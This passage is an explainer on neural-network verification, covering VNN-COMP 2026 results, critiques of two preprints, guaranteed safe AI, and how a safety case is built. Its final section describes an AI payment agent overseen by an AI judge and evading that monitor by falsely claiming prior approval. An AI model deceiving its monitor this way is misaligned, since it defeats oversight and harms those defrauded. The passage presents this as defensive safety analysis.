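These results describe the worst case, and verifiers often do much better. Researchers have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct proof or refutation and lost 150 for an incorrect result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The organisers counted one of its results as incorrect.

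The table gives the winner's results for six groups of problems.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying that a controller is safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying small images, with a short time limit | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
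| Sorting images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Generating images of a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Checking the collision networks has become much faster. When Katz and colleagues introduced their ten properties in 2017, a single check could take days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

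How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but only five of their input numbers can vary. The networks with 100 classes are smaller, but 3,072 of their input numbers can vary, and the winner left a fifth of the problems unsolved.

One entrant, SuperSimple, illustrates how much more work it takes to prove a property than to refute one. Its developer deliberately kept it basic. It runs an attack and, if that fails, tries to prove the property with simple bounds, without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 refutations, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the designers of some problem sets had removed properties that simple bounds could prove. For other sets, however, they had removed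 properties that simple attacks could refute.

Refutations were also easier to check. The organisers ran the network on each supposed bad input to see whether it broke the rule. They had no such test for a claimed proof, so when two programs disagreed, they accepted the proof unless the other program supplied a valid bad input. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every program to output proofs that others can check. Until then, anyone relying on one of the 1,982 proved properties has to trust the winner's code.

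Trust is a more pressing concern for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It proved 1,947 properties and refuted 1,161, and the organisers counted none of its results as incorrect.

### How far this is from language models

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. The smallest language model that Angell and colleagues tested has about a billion parameters. Two image classifiers in the competition use the Transformer design, as language models do, but they have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

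Most of the image properties are also modest. A typical one requires the network's answer to stay the same if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Larger changes are harder to withstand. For one standard set of small images, developers trained a network to resist changes of up to 2/255. It classified 84% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66% that no change within that limit leads to a wrong answer. For a similar network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, the figures were only 57% and 35%.

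In one group of problems that does concern language, a language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network with 4,000 parameters classifies the lists, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The property requires the network to correctly classify every list within a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of a question. A proof covers infinitely many lists, but it concerns only the small network. It does not apply to a rewording that the language model turns into a list outside the box.

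For some idealised transformers, the theoretical limits are stricter than for ReLU networks. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of one class of transformers is *EXPSPACE-complete*, so in the worst case a verifier needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Unlike the limits based on NP, this limit does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

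### Guarantees without a time limit

The first row of the table concerns a more ambitious kind of property. A controller steers a system such as a robot, and a second network, the *certificate*, marks some of the system's possible states as safe. The verifier has to prove two things about all states in a bounded region:

- Every state marked safe obeys the constraint, for instance that the robot does not touch a wall.
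- If the current state is marked safe, so is the next one.

The second condition makes "marked safe" an invariant, like the one in the proof of Dijkstra's remainder program. So if the robot starts in a state marked safe, it never touches the wall.

The winner proved six of these twelve properties, giving those certificates a guarantee that no amount of testing could provide. It refuted the other six, exposing faults in their certificates. The systems are small, with two to six numbers describing each state, and the guarantee depends on the equations used for the robot's movement.

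### Allowing a small share of failures

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap*, an unreviewed preprint, that verification remains coNP-complete even if a developer accepts failures on a tiny share of inputs. The proof starts from a logical formula with m variables. An AI system receives m bits, acts safely if they make the formula true, and acts unsafely otherwise. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and checking this is coNP-complete. If the formula is false for even one input, the system's error rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ, so a tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ allows no failures.

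Yao then chooses a tolerance ε below 2⁻ᵐ. A single input makes up 2⁻ᵐ of all inputs, so this tolerance permits no failures. For a system with 20-bit inputs, the theorem covers tolerances below about one in a million, and one failure among the 1,048,576 inputs exceeds them.

Yao applies the theorem to a tolerance of one in a billion, which Yao considers necessary for high-impact AI. That tolerance is below 2⁻ᵐ, the fraction of all m-bit inputs that a single input represents, only when inputs have at most 29 bits. A tester could then try all of them, at most 537 million. With longer inputs, one in a billion allows at least one failure, and the proof no longer applies. Testers can instead rely on the 3/n bound, which requires 3 billion random inputs without a failure.

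Random inputs may of course be unlike those that users or attackers choose. Yao makes a related point in defence of worst-case analysis: a highly capable system with the wrong goals would seek out edge cases. But an edge case is an input on which a system fails, whereas the worst case in the theorem is a system that is hard to verify. A system may face very hostile inputs and still be easy to verify. For example, we can add a neuron to any network with output y and make it output

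2.5 − ReLU(2.5 − y)

instead. ReLU is never negative, so the new output never exceeds 2.5, whatever the rest of the network does. Outputs that were already at most 2.5 stay the same.

Yao also claims that safe settings make up a zero share of all possible settings of a ReLU network's weights. The two-neuron network is a counterexample if the limit is 6. Its output is at most 3, so any small enough change to its weights keeps the output below 6, and the safe settings therefore have positive volume.

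### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, also an unreviewed preprint, considers three qualities that people want in a verifier:

- *Soundness*: it never certifies a system that violates the property.
- *Completeness*: it certifies every system that satisfies the property.
- *Tractability*: it is fast, in the sense used for NP.

Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but not all three. A verifier that checks every combination of neurons is sound and complete but slow. One that uses interval bounds is sound and fast, but it leaves some safe systems uncertified. A verifier that certifies every system is fast and complete, but it is useless because it also certifies the unsafe ones.

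For ReLU networks, the conclusion follows from Katz and colleagues' theorem if some questions in NP have no fast solution, as nearly all computer scientists believe. (Agarwal calls the question about all inputs NP-complete, but it belongs to coNP. The difference doesn't affect speed, because a fast method for that question would also answer whether some input fails, and vice versa.) For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal relies on Rice's theorem, but acknowledges that deployed language models cannot, because their input length and precision are limited.

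Agarwal presents a second theorem as an independent barrier. Like Santos-Grueiro's theorem, it concerns two systems that agree on the finitely many inputs a verifier has tried. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 on inputs above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and is acceptable if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between these numbers, so a tester who tries no input there cannot tell them apart.

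But this assumes that the verifier only runs the system. A verifier that reads the system's parameter θ can compare it with 0.05, and is sound, complete and fast. The second theorem therefore limits testing but does not apply to verifiers that examine weights or code.

Agarwal's own experiment uses a verifier of this other kind on a trained network with 2 inputs and 32 ReLU neurons, which should output at least 0.5 at every point of a square. Interval bounds proved this for a smaller square with 49% of the area but were inconclusive for one with 64%. For the whole square, they proved only that the output is at least 0.0002. Agarwal attributes the gap to the second theorem. However, the bounds cover all the points in a square together, so a shortage of test inputs cannot be the cause. The bounds may be too loose, as in the two-neuron network, or the trained network's output may fall below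 0.5 somewhere. A verifier that splits the square further could probably find out which, since the network has only 32 neurons and the best programs in the competition settled every problem about collision networks with 300 neurons.

### Guaranteed safe AI

All these proofs are about what a network computes. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework for proving what an AI system does to the world, under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

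- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it does not.

Suppose an AI system controls a machine that makes DNA, and the specification is that its products never harm anyone. The world model would have to predict what any DNA sequence can do in a human body, but biologists have no complete model of even a single human cell. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the state of the body to begin the calculation.

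Writing the specification can be just as difficult. A specification for a chatbot that must not spread misinformation would have to cover a genuine photograph with a misleading caption. A rule against damaging other people's computers involves both difficulties, because an ordinary request might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and the verifier has no description of that bug.

Supporters of formal proof answer that engineers can choose to build systems whose safety can be proved. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who made a similar proposal in 2023, want engineers to do this, and CSER gives the same answer to arguments from the halting problem. For the DNA machine, engineers could replace "never harms anyone" with "never makes a sequence on this list of known pathogens". This rule is about the machine's software and hardware, so proving that the machine follows it does not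 require a model of the human body.

The narrower rule is provable because it leaves out the difficult part, which is recognizing dangerous sequences that nobody has put on the list. Those sequences will pass. The proof is still valuable, since it rules out the easiest route to a known pathogen, but it supports a much weaker claim than the original. People could also use proof-carrying code to accept programs from an AI system they do not trust.

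### Three gaps between a proof and a safe system

A system can be unsafe despite a correct safety proof for three reasons, and the competition has examples of each. The specification may omit something that matters, the world may differ from the model, or the deployed system may differ from the one in the proof.

The *specification gap* is the difference between the formal rule and what people want. For example, in one group of problems about networks that recognise objects from a robot's camera, the rule requires the same answer if the camera moves very slightly, in some cases by a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot that drives across a room needs much more than this. A proof cannot reveal the gap, because it starts from the rule as written.

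The *model gap* is the difference between the world model and the world. One network in the competition steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can list all the images a real camera might record, so researchers connected the controller to a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. A proof covers every image this generator can produce, but it does not cover a snowy taxiway if the generator never learned to produce images of snow.

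The world can also change after the proof. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that improves how a drug binds to a protein. This may be harmless today, but if a pathogen later emerges that uses a closely related binding, the same work could help someone do harm. A world model built before the pathogen existed would not include it.

The *deployment gap* is the difference between the system in the proof and the one that runs. Many verifiers model the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a typical computer calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, because it rounds the first sum to 100,000,000. If it subtracts before it adds the 1, the result is 1. A network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines that add in a different order. Ladner and colleagues had to use one exact software version for checking bad inputs,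 and they acknowledge that some borderline cases might come out differently elsewhere.

Sometimes the verified network deliberately differs from the one in use. Some databases use a tree of small networks to find records, but the tree was inconvenient for verifiers, so one set of verification problems replaces it with a single larger network. A proof about the larger network does not transfer to the tree. Similarly, a developer who retrains a verified network, compresses it or gives it new tools needs a new proof, or an argument that the old one still applies.

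Engineers can largely close the deployment gap for software by verifying the code in the form in which it will run and including rounding in the calculation. Narrowing the model gap requires measurements, and a monitor can warn when an input falls outside the region that the proof covers. To narrow the specification gap, people have to look for harms that the rule permits.

### Safety cases

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers gather these kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide an overall claim into smaller ones and support each with a proof, test results or monitoring. Agarwal similarly recommends that developers state which inputs a safety claim covers, how strong the guarantee is and what it does not cover.

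Suppose that a company lets an AI agent make payments and claims that it will make fewer than one fraudulent payment a year on average. An AI judge examines each request, and a simple gate releases the money only if the judge approves. The gate also stops the agent for the rest of the year once the judge has blocked 100 requests. The company could support the claim as follows:

1. It proves that the gate's code never releases a payment without approval and always stops the agent after 100 blocked requests.
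2. It tests the judge on 3,000 independent fraudulent requests. If the judge blocks them all, the 3/n bound puts its miss rate at 0.1% or less, with 95% confidence.
3. It calculates the expected number of fraudulent payments. With a miss rate of β, on average at most 100 × β/(1 − β) get through before the agent stops. For β = 0.1%, this is about 0.1 a year.

The gate needs a proof because tests could not show that it works on every input. Nobody knows how to define fraud formally, as a proof about the judge would require, so the judge has to be tested instead. The limit of 100, which the gate enforces while the agent runs, replaces an assumption about how often the agent will attempt fraud. No finite record of the agent's behaviour could confirm that assumption.

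The judge's miss rate is the weakest part, because the agent may write requests unlike those in the test. For example, it might falsely claim that someone has already approved the payment, which misled most of the judges in Ray's experiments. If the miss rate were 20%, about 25 fraudulent payments would get through before the agent stopped, even though the proof about the gate would still be correct.

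The company therefore has to keep checking the payments the judge approved. If the miss rate were 0.1%, the probability of three or more fraudulent payments in a year would be below 1 in 6,000. An auditor who finds three has strong evidence that the safety case is wrong, and the company should stop the agent without waiting for the limit of 100.
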